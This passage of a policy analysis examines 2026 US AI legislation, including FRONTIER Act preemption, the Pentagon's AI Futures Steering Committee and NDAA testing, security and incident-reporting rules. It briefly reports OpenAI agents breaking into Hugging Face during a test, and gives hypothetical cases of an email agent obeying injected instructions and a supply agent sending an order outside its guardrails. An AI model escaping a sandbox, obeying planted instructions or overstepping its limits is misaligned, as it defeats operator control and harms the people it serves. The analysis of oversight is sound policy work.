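The preemption clause in the June draft was broader, covering state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office told Saxena that it would apply to a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act seems not to affect that law, because the law does not concern catastrophic risk. But the draft's preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, while Section 9 has no expiry date. In December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quoted Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objecting to the three-year clause: "Three years is a lifetime in AI". By that argument,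 Section 9 is also a problem because, though narrower, it is permanent.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft because it would have preempted state laws, endorsed the new bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, a release from Trahan's office. The advocacy group ARI gave a more mixed assessment in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, supported the bill but asked Congress not to displace state laws before their federal replacements were ready. The bill would leave a gap because Section 9 has no delayed start. States would lose their powers at enactment, a year before the federal duty to publish a risk plan begins.

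Section 9 is also loosely worded. California's law already exists, so it is unclear in what sense its obligations are "new". The passage on incident reporting refers to "an AI model" rather than a frontier model, so, read literally, it would stop a state from requiring incident reports from small developers that the federal law does not cover.

On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. By November 29 she had not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised bill would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The July bill has no rules specific to that practice, although its quarterly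 summaries might cover some of the risk. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

His reluctance is understandable. LawAI described him as a longtime advocate of preemption who supported a broad moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. A statement from Jay Obernolte's office presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, whereas a federal floor would allow state rules to keep differing.

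Courts would have to decide which state laws were stricter. Fiefia's own Utah bill, HB 286, for example, would have given developers 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but it would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue, which the FRONTIER Act does not. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the two clause by clause or as a whole.

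Industry groups reasonably complain about inconsistent rules, but the complaint is weaker for this bill than for AI laws in general. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast noted that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws generally, while Section 9(b) mostly affects a few companies that can afford lawyers in every state. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, suggested at the December panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and let federal law override other state laws where the two conflict. The choice between a floor and a ceiling would then matter less at first, but a ceiling would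 still stop states from responding to new dangers.

### The competing bills

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, was one of several other proposals competing for attention by late 2026. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill was a response to the Hugging Face breach, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that it might not have covered that breach, because it applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing.

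In the Senate, Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were negotiating a rival bill. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of another AI bill.

All of these proposals have sponsors from both parties, and all would let companies keep building more capable models under some form of oversight. Republicans have helped write bills on auditing and even suspending individual models. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, are instead the lead sponsors of a proposed ban on superintelligence.

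The House also gained an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Beyer, Moran and the Democrat George Whitesides chair the caucus, which has more than two dozen members. It plans to help write AI bills and to assess why AI systems malfunction. A caucus cannot approve legislation, so its bills would still have to go through the committees.

### Why the bills stalled

Splitting the draft meant fewer committees were involved, but the FRONTIER Act still went to both the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan pressed Energy and Commerce on September 1 to take it up. Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November, and then to recombine the pieces into one bill for a floor vote in December. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he said at a conference in September. A special House committee on AI could avoid some of these delays, but Lau and colleagues cited a Semafor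 report that some incoming Democratic chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

Preemption is a harder problem because the sponsors needed it to hold their coalition together. It gives Republicans and the industry a reason to accept audits, but it also gives many Democrats and state officials a reason to oppose the bill. Opposition in the states is bipartisan. In June, 203 state lawmakers (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

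Speaker Johnson's reluctance to act before the elections was another obstacle. In September, 107 Democrats asked him to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. Democrats who preferred stronger rules also had little to gain by passing Trahan's compromise with Obernolte in 2026. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably become the main bill instead.

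Trump's dismissal of the danger also made a vote less attractive to Republicans. His administration supports a national standard, but the framework it published in March called for a "minimally burdensome" one. In February the White House had written to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, the Fiefia bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That bill had the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act, and also required safety plans and incident reports. The White House objects to state AI laws in particular, so the letter is only partial evidence of how Trump would treat the FRONTIER Act, but it suggests he would need broad preemption of state laws in return for signing such a bill.

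### What the new majorities can do

In November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to Lau and colleagues. An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. From January 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote. House Democrats could then pass, without Republican votes, a version of the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption. Lieu, whom colleagues elected to the fourth-ranking post in the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He would also reject federal standards that act as a ceiling.

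Even if united, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and, if every member voted, about 31 in the House. Floor preemption would make both harder, because it removes the concession that won over Obernolte and other Republicans. A bill that displaced state laws would be easier for Trump to sign, but it would lose some Democrats, including Lieu.

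State governments could increase the pressure for a deal. Democrats took full control of six more states in November and now hold 30 governorships. If those states pass their own frontier AI laws, companies will be more eager for a national standard, and Republicans may have to accept stricter federal requirements to get one.

Democrats will be able to investigate AI companies without Trump's signature. They have already signaled that they will look into how the companies disclose safety incidents, and their committee chairs will be able to subpoena records that no federal law yet requires the companies to report.

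## What must the Pentagon's committee on general AI do?

Section 1535 of the 2026 defense act deals with AGI by name and is already law, unlike S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act as of early December 2026. It orders the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. They must plan for AI systems more capable than any that exist and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The section gives them no authority over AI companies or over which systems the Pentagon buys or uses.

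### From S. 2604 to Section 1535

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed the committee on July 31, 2025, in a short stand-alone bill, *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, became a cosponsor on November 20, according to the bill's status file at GovInfo (2025), the government's publishing service. The file lists no action after the Senate referred the bill to the Armed Services Committee.

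Rounds did not need a separate vote because the Senate's defense bill, S. 2296, was already moving. The Senate Armed Services Committee had reported it two weeks before Rounds filed his own bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The research service classes the two as related bills. The Senate passed S. 2296 on October 9 by 77 to 20, and the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees then settled the final text without a formal conference. The text they released in early December gave the AGI committee a new name and a broader mandate.

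| | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks | None |
| Policy for future systems | None | Evaluation, adoption, governance and risk mitigation |
| Strategy | Adopting AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | Adopting, governing and overseeing advanced AI, with guardrails for human decision-making |
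| Money | Options such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | Broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Rounds's version and the enacted version give the committee the same members, report date and end date. Rounds's version was mainly a plan for acquiring AGI, including how to finance it. Under the enacted version, the Pentagon is still expected to adopt advanced AI, but the committee must answer many more questions about the risks.

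Four of the committee's six tasks mention AGI, so the missing definition matters. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed people at "any task". Rounds's bill required only "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat people at programming, planning and intelligence analysis, but failed at a few jobs most people find easy, might be AGI under his definition but would not be under IBM's. If the committee predicted AGI by 2035 without choosing a definition, such a system would leave it unclear whether the forecast had come true.

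Dropping the definition also has an advantage. Most of the tasks cover "advanced" AI, so members who think AGI is decades away must still plan for more capable systems. This advantage seems to justify the change, provided the committee states its own definition in its report.

The committee must write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, but the section gives no date for the comparison. If "existing" refers to December 2025, when the act became law, the policy should cover models that companies released in 2026. If it refers to whatever exists at any given time, each new model would fall outside the policy as soon as it was released. The gap would be partial, because a separate Pentagon team must write tests for models already in use.

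### The members and their tasks

The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, chair the committee together. The enacted text, which the AI law database AGORA reproduces in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), names eleven other members:

- the deputy chiefs of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau;
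- the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget;
- the chief digital and AI officer, who runs the Pentagon's AI office.

The secretary may add representatives of the military departments, innovation centers and other parts of the Pentagon. These officials control most of the money and programs that a plan for advanced AI would need. But the list of required members omits the under secretary for policy, one of the officials who must approve a new autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It also does not include a specialist in loss of control, though the secretary could add both.

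The committee must forecast how AI could reach AGI over several time periods. The forecast must cover frontier models, agents, brain-inspired computing, cognitive science, chip design and the infrastructure needed to run new systems at scale. The committee must also assess how US adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to build AGI, and develop defenses against such uses.

The committee's other main job is to prepare for the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI. It must write the policy for future systems and analyze how they would affect commanders, training and resources. It must also produce a strategy with "measurable goals" that can guide budget decisions. The strategy must include guardrails that prevent misuse and maintain appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical".

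An AI system might assign hundreds of drones to targets and revise the assignments every few seconds. The commander may have a button that stops it, but too little time to judge whether to press it. Section 1535 requires the committee to assess this kind of problem, including whether people can override the AI. It does not require the Pentagon to buy only systems that people can override, and the Pentagon could conclude that human review of each decision is impractical.

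The committee formulates a policy, but the section does not require the secretary to adopt it. He would probably find it awkward to ignore a policy that his deputy helped write.

The committee's tasks may also conflict. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, who helped the Pentagon set up its AI office, discussed two proposals that each solve one problem and worsen another. A government project to build AGI quickly might preserve the US lead but push China to race, which could make the world less stable. A moratorium would reduce the danger of a rogue AI but could let China get ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon. Mitre advised leaders not to optimize for any one problem. Section 1535 is partly consistent with that advice, because it requires the same people to consider both foreign competitors and control of the Pentagon's own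 systems.

### How many meetings come before the report?

The secretary had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. If the committee met that day and then only as often as the law requires, it would meet again around July 1, October 1 and January 1, making four meetings before the report is due. If it first met three months later, it would hold three. Basumallik and colleagues also counted three or four. If the secretary created the committee late, on July 1, and it then waited three months to meet, it would hold only two.

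The chairs can call more meetings than the minimum. If they don't, the members would have about 30 days after the January session to finish a report on six broad subjects, so they would have to settle most of it by October. The committee has no staff or budget, so the members would also need to borrow people from their own offices for research and drafting.

The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report. The rest may go in a classified annex. By then Democrats will chair the committees that receive the report.

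After that, the committee must meet at least three more times, in about April, July and October 2027, but no further report or other product is due. The section expires on December 31, 2027. Basumallik and colleagues think the work done in these last eleven months could have more effect than the report, because the committee could update its policies and help the rest of the department apply them. They doubt this will happen unless members of Congress keep asking about it.

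### What the public knows of its work

On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth with six subjects for the committee to study. The letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), is almost entirely about China. Banks asked how far Chinese developers were behind American ones, what Chinese leaders thought about AGI and superintelligence, and how Chinese companies handled security. He also asked how China might sabotage American AI development, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese project from signs such as power use, cooling or chip shipments.

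Banks also asked about "rapid capability amplification", in which AI becomes so good at AI research that progress speeds up sharply. He asked whether this could give one country a lasting lead, and how the Pentagon would know if China was close to it.

These questions are more specific than the section, and the committee could use them to decide what information it needs from the intelligence agencies. But none of the questions covers how American commanders would keep control of the Pentagon's own AI. If Congress asks only about Banks's subjects, the committee will have more reason to finish its work on adversaries than its work on human oversight.

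Banks requested a staff briefing within 60 days, by May 2, but there seems to be no public record of whether it took place. His later letters concerned other parts of the government. In May he wrote to five officials outside the Pentagon about security threats from advanced AI, according to his office's *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that in June he urged the administration to consider, in its voluntary testing of advanced models, that AI might learn to improve itself without human help.

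Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by June 30 that the Pentagon had created the committee on time or that the committee had met. There seems to have been no announcement between then and early December. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because the section does not require the Pentagon to tell Congress or the public that the committee exists or has met. The committee may be meeting privately.

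The Pentagon has been much more open about its efforts to use AI faster. Its GenAI.mil Task Force, which promotes a department-wide AI platform, has two named leaders and has placed technical experts inside military units, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). At a September event covered in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that up to two million people a week used the platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 users of AI across the department before it. He also rejected calls for an industry slowdown as "unilateral disarmament".

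Stanley's office comes with a seat on the steering committee. His remarks suggest which part of an adoption strategy would interest him most, but they do not show that he opposes the committee's work, since an official can favor speed and still plan carefully for loss of control. Senator Blumenthal made a broader complaint the same month, arguing that the Pentagon could be very effective at assessing the risks of AI but had so far avoided that responsibility. *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, quotes him but does not connect his remark to the committee.

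In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which also competes for the committee members' time. It is meant to coordinate AI policy across the government, and its report is due in 120 days, or around February 2027. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is also a member of the steering committee by law. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* quoted Representative Trahan's criticism that the new group lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorization. The steering committee has that authorization, but the White House group has a more powerful audience. Michael's staff could reasonably write one set of findings for both reports. This would save work, but the White House group is looking at risks to banks, farms and power grids, and it could easily leave out the questions about military command.

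### Will it make the Pentagon plan?

Supporters of the committee argue that without it the Pentagon would neglect general AI. Programs there compete for money and for the attention of senior officials, and a technology that does not exist yet has few advocates. Basumallik and colleagues think a deadline set by Congress could force the department to prepare. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* described the committee as high-level "institutional infrastructure" for monitoring and governing powerful AI. That description is generous, because the committee has no staff and less than two years to work.

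The opposing view is that Congress sometimes creates such committees to show concern. Deputy secretaries and vice chiefs are busy, so they may send subordinates, who lack the authority to settle a dispute between, say, the Air Force and the budget office. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the subordinates might then write a report that meets the legal requirement but postpones the hard decisions.

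Past Pentagon committees offer some support for the optimists. Basumallik and colleagues note that the department has used similar bodies to spur action on software modernization and autonomous systems, although they do not measure the results. Those committees also had an easier task, because the Pentagon already had software to modernize and drones to buy, so a committee could push existing programs to move faster. The Pentagon has no AGI program to speed up, so even a diligent committee would produce mostly documents at first, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether its members had taken the work seriously.

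A useful report from the committee would define AGI, list the developments that would change its forecast, and make a particular office responsible for each recommendation. The best evidence that the committee's work had an effect would be funding. The section calls for resource requirements and goals that can guide budgeting, so Congress can check whether the Pentagon's next budget request includes money for anything the committee recommended.

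### The 2027 defense bill

The House and Senate versions of the 2027 bill seem to leave the committee unchanged. Basumallik and colleagues' July account of the two markups covers weapons policy, reporting of AI incidents, the use of AI agents and competition among suppliers, but no change to Section 1535. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee proposed a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and an update to the policy on autonomous systems.

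Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that would put the chief digital and AI officer in charge of coordinating the Pentagon's AI activities. It would rewrite part of the 2019 law that supplies Section 1535's definition of AI, but it concerns the AI office rather than the committee.

The committee's authority runs through the end of 2027, so it does not need the 2027 bill to continue. Members of Congress could use the fiscal 2028 defense bill to extend the committee, give it a staff or define AGI. The Armed Services Committees would normally begin writing that bill within months of receiving the report.

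## How must the military test and secure the AI it uses?

While the steering committee plans for AI that does not exist yet, other sections of the 2026 defense act cover AI that the military and intelligence agencies already have. Section 1533 covers testing, and Sections 1512 and 1513 cover security. Section 1534 provides isolated environments where staff can try out AI, and Sections 6601 to 6603 apply to the intelligence agencies. None of these sections sets rules for how companies train models, though Section 1513 will set conditions for companies that want to sell them to the Pentagon.

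### The assessment framework

Section 1533 orders the Secretary of Defense to create a team to write one standard framework for assessing AI models. The chief digital and AI officer leads the team, whose members come from the military departments, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the offices for information technology, research and purchasing. The text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the framework to include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for models the Pentagon is considering and a process for approving each proposed use of a model.

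Congress left the team to set the standards, including how often a model may be wrong and which ethical principles apply. Basumallik and colleagues find this partly understandable, because a threshold written into law could soon be out of date and hard to change. They would still have liked more guidance on undefined terms such as "ultimate use case-based risk", which determines how thoroughly the Pentagon must assess a model. For example, one office might use a model to summarize repair records while another uses it to summarize intelligence before an air strike. The team could test both uses alike because both involve summarizing documents, or treat the second as far riskier.

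The section also does not require the secretary to fix a system that fails its assessment or to stop using it. He must brief the defense committees within 30 days of finishing the assessments, but only on his progress in carrying out the section, so members may have to ask for the results.

The framework is due by June 1, 2027, more than 17 months after the act became law. The Pentagon then has until January 1, 2028, to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year, so the team could fall behind. The framework must include procedures for using other federal agencies' assessments, which might save some time. Those agencies could include CAISI.

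The team ends on December 31, 2030. Another Pentagon office must then take over its duties, and the secretary must report on that office's work every year for three years.

### Which systems count as major

The Pentagon has to assess only its "major" AI systems. A system is major if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is part of, or materially affects, an information system that federal security rules class as high-impact, or whose compromise would do serious harm;
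- at least 500 people in the department use it each year;
- it supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's ordinary business.

The definition leaves out any system that the Pentagon uses solely for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed for operations.

A department-wide chatbot would almost certainly count as major. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has up to two million users a week, about 4,000 times as many as the definition requires, and office work is enough to meet the condition on purpose. Only the condition on harm is in doubt, but staff paste documents into a chatbot, and the Pentagon would find it hard to argue that a breach exposing them would not be serious. It would therefore have to assess the chatbot by January 2028.

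A much more powerful model might have only 50 users, all specialists who plan cyberattacks on foreign military networks. The model clearly supports military operations, and the harm could be serious if an enemy tampered with it. But it has too few users to count as major, so the secretary does not have to assess it under the framework, however capable it is.

The specialists' model would still be subject to the process for approving uses and to the security rules in Sections 1512 and 1513. The team could also choose to apply the framework, which is supposed to cover all the models the Pentagon currently uses. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how far the framework governs systems that are not major. If the specialists were only experimenting with the model, the research exclusion would also apply. It would end once they used the model in a real operation, though the model would still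 have only 50 users.

The section is based on the number of users a system has, but it does not define whether two installations of one model are the same system. If 20 offices each had an installation with 50 users, 1,000 people would be using the model, but the Pentagon could perhaps treat it as 20 small systems. The number of users is also a poor measure for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, because one person can run many at once.

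There is a reasonable case for a threshold, since the Pentagon could hardly assess every small tool in seven months and an error in a chatbot with two million users can spread very widely. However, the number of users is a poor guide to how much damage a system could do in a single use. Basumallik and colleagues argue that the systems left out may include the department's most advanced and the hardest to monitor. They want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess these systems, and perhaps to require standards for them in a later bill. Congress could also count any system the team rates as high-risk as major, however few people use it.

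### Security rules and the companies they reach

Section 1512 applies to the whole Pentagon and has no minimum number of users. It gave the secretary 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity of AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (ETO AGORA, 2025) lists the attacks that the policy must address, including jailbreaks, tampering with a model, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, an AI agent that sorts email might forward the whole inbox to a stranger because an email contained instructions to do so. The policy must also cover auditing, monitoring and staff training.

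By August 31, 2026, the secretary also had to report to the Armed Services Committees on how well the Pentagon protects its AI. The report had to cover the risks from software that staff use without permission, including models from foreign countries of concern. Unauthorized use is hard to measure, but the report would have been much less useful without it, since staff who cannot get an approved tool may use an unapproved one.

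Section 1513 extends the security requirements to contractors. The Pentagon must write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, then change its contract rules to require companies to follow it. The framework must cover insider threats, theft, tampering, counterfeit parts and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). In a January note for clients, Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026) called the section "an important first". They expected the Pentagon to add the framework to its purchasing regulations and to its program for certifying contractors' cybersecurity.

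Section 1513 applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. The technology it covers includes source code, training data and model weights (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems and must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

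The Pentagon's security requirements could affect a developer's other business. If a company sells the Pentagon access to the same model it sells to the public, a thief could steal the weights from either copy. Guarding only the Pentagon's copy would achieve little, so the company might have to protect the weights everywhere, and its other customers would benefit. The ban on Huawei equipment similarly reached beyond federal purchases. But the Pentagon must tailor its requirements narrowly where it can, and a developer can avoid them by not selling to the Pentagon. A developer that sold only through a cloud company might also avoid them, unless the new contract rules required the cloud company to pass them on.

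Section 1513 has two other weaknesses. It sets no date for finishing the framework or changing the contract rules, only a deadline of June 16, 2026, for an update to Congress. It also directs the secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, but doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress may have to keep pressing the Pentagon to take the risks seriously when it weighs the two.

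Both sections are mainly about people who attack or steal an AI system. A model that ignored its operators' orders could meet every requirement in Section 1513, as long as nobody stole it or tampered with it. The team under Section 1533 is responsible for finding out whether a model does what its operators want.

### Isolated places to try AI

Section 1534, which is mostly about speed, required the Pentagon to set up a task force on AI sandboxes by April 1, 2026. These are secure, isolated computing environments where people can use, train and test AI without affecting working systems. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025), sandboxes must suit everyone from beginners to experts. The task force must list the Pentagon's existing sandboxes, find out what users need, and speed up security approvals where possible.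 It ends on January 1, 2030.

Basumallik and colleagues praise the attention to training, because staff need somewhere to make mistakes safely. They want the task force to plan how a successful experiment moves into regular use, which the section hardly addresses. That move also matters for safety, because a system that the Pentagon uses only for sandbox experiments does not count as major, so the duty to assess it can begin only when it leaves the sandbox. A system deployed in early 2027 could be in use for months before the assessment framework exists.

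The task force also has no explicit duty to check whether an AI system could escape a sandbox. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Section 1534 requires sandboxes to be isolated, but the task force's listed duties concern access, cost and guidance for users. It would be sensible for the task force to test the isolation too, at least for sandboxes in which staff build agents.

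### The intelligence agencies

The 2026 defense act includes that year's intelligence authorization, and the text the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) published has three sections on how intelligence agencies protect and use AI.

Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign governments. The guidance must identify which parts of the supply chain would help an adversary most if it gained access to them. The agency may share the guidance with private companies and may work with them voluntarily on the safety and security of models, including by providing computing power. Companies do not have to follow the guidance, and the section sets no deadline for the agency. Section 6601 is therefore much weaker than Section 1513, but it is broader because a developer with no Pentagon contract could still use the guidance.

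Section 6602 requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate how well its AI performs, whether bought or built. The evaluation must cover safety, fairness, accountability and lawfulness, among other things. The requirement has no minimum number of users, so if the 50 specialists worked for an intelligence agency, the agency would have to evaluate their model. A combatant command using the same model would have no such duty under Section 1533. Some intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, are part of the Pentagon, so two offices in the same department could have different duties for the same model.

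Section 6603 requires the government's existing AI policies for intelligence work to apply, as far as possible, to commercial models that agencies run on classified networks. The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official chosen by the director of national intelligence, must set testing standards in proportion to risk. The section gives translation and recognizing objects in images as examples of uses to test, but does not mention AI agents. It also requires standards for secure places where agencies can test models before buying them, but does not quite require agencies to do the testing.

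Officials may not cite Section 6603 as authority to make a vendor alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint. The section does not define "viewpoint", and a vendor might argue that this limit covers some requests to change a model's answers on political subjects.

*The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, December 2025) predicted that the act would shape military and intelligence uses of AI for decades. That seems more plausible for the intelligence sections, which amend standing law and have no end date, than for the Pentagon's assessment team and sandbox task force, which both end in 2030.

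### Did the Pentagon meet the deadlines?

These sections set seven deadlines in 2026, six of which had passed by early December.

| Date in 2026 | What was due | Section |
|---|---|---|
| April 1 | Sandbox task force | 1534 |
| June 1 | Assessment team | 1533 |
| June 16 | AI security policy | 1512 |
| June 16 | Update to Congress on security rules for AI and contractors | 1513 |
| August 1 | Briefing to Congress on the sandbox task force | 1534 |
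| August 31 | Report to Congress on AI security | 1512 |
| December 18 | List of AI systems that intelligence agencies could share | 6602 |

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met any of the six deadlines. Basumallik and colleagues listed several of them in July but did not say whether the department had met them. The four Pentagon sections require the department to report to and brief congressional committees but not to publish anything, so it could have met every deadline without the public knowing. The committees should know by now whether the assessment team exists, because the secretary had to brief them within 30 days of creating it.

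### A strategy that favors speed

On January 9, 2026, three weeks after the act became law, Hegseth issued an AI strategy with different priorities. It said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its operators intend, so the strategy in effect accepts that some systems will sometimes act in ways nobody wanted. The strategy also told officials to approach such tradeoffs as if the country were at war. According to Kraus, it created a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove obstacles to the Pentagon's progress on AI.

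There are good arguments for speed. A military that takes a year to approve each model will always use old ones, and an old model is not necessarily safer. For tasks such as drafting memos, a few errors may do less harm than a long delay. But the strategy's comparison does not distinguish between uses, whereas Section 1533 requires deeper assessments for riskier uses. Imperfect alignment is a much smaller problem in a system that schedules truck repairs than in one that recommends targets.

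The strategy cannot cancel a duty that Congress wrote into law, so the Pentagon must still assess its major systems. But the law lets the department decide how hard the tests are. The chief digital and AI officer could comply with the section by producing a short checklist on time. This is probably the most likely way for the strategy to weaken the act, and it would be hard to detect from outside the department.

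The two agree more closely on security. Kraus noted that Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it "securely", which fits Sections 1512 and 1513. Security also protects the military's lead over its rivals, so officials who care mainly about speed have reason to support it. Testing for loss of control has fewer likely supporters in the department.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to update their purchasing processes so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The framework for assessing models is not due until June 2027, eight months later. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether the Pentagon would coordinate the review with the team's guidelines for buying future models, and Section 1533 sets no separate date for those guidelines. The team could issue them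 early, before the new purchasing process becomes routine. If it waits until June 2027, the Pentagon will probably have bought many models under rules written for speed, and officials will be reluctant to reopen those contracts.

Vendors also have an interest in clear standards. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly disputed the terms of a contract. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to make sure the Pentagon applies the same standards openly to every developer, instead of reacting to individual disputes.

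### What the 2027 bill would add

The House's main AI proposals for the Pentagon in the 2027 bill began in a subcommittee, which released its text in May. That text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, includes a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly. MeriTalk reported that the bill the full committee approved in June included the incident program. Later versions may differ.

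**The incident program.** One Pentagon official would collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, look for patterns and issue warnings. The official would sort each report by whether it needs a response from the whole department, one program or a local unit. Only a report that needs a department-wide response would require a written plan to correct the problem, with a check that any fixes in the plan were in place before the system could stay in use. The secretary would report to Congress every year from 2027 through 2031.

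An incident is any event in which an AI system does one of the following:

- causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security;
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails;
- makes a mission materially less effective or reliable, in real or realistic conditions;
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The text would cover most serious cases of an AI system acting against instructions, though it does not use the term loss of control. If a supply agent's approved settings forbid it to send a fuel order without an officer's consent and it sends one, that would be an incident even if the order was correct, because the agent went outside its guardrails. If an officer had only typed "don't send this yet" and the agent sent a correct order anyway, the case would be less clear, because the text does not specify whether one user's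 instruction is a guardrail, and a correct order might do no harm. But staff who found that the agent often ignored such instructions would have a vulnerability to report, because that term includes systemic problems that could lead to unintended behavior.

This definition is more workable than the one in S. 2938, which is too broad, or the FRONTIER Act, which has none. It also covers near misses and problems found during testing. The program has no minimum number of users, so the 50 specialists would have to report incidents with their model even if the Pentagon never assessed it. An official might well decide that only one program needed to respond to a problem in such a small system, and the bill would then not require a written plan.

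The program would cover incidents that arise from AI systems "within the Department of Defense", so it would apply to developers only through their work for the Pentagon. If a company's model escaped its controls in the company's own laboratory, the company would not have to report it, even if the Pentagon used the same model. The program would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either.

Contractors and subcontractors could report problems voluntarily, and the Pentagon could not punish them for reports made in good faith, but the text would not stop a developer from dismissing an employee who reported a fault in its model. The secretary would also have to require "prompt" reporting, though the bill leaves unclear whether that duty falls on contractors or only on the Pentagon's own staff. He could settle this by writing the duty into contracts. The official would also need timely access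 to logs and information about models. Developers hold much of this, so the Pentagon would probably have to negotiate for it before buying.

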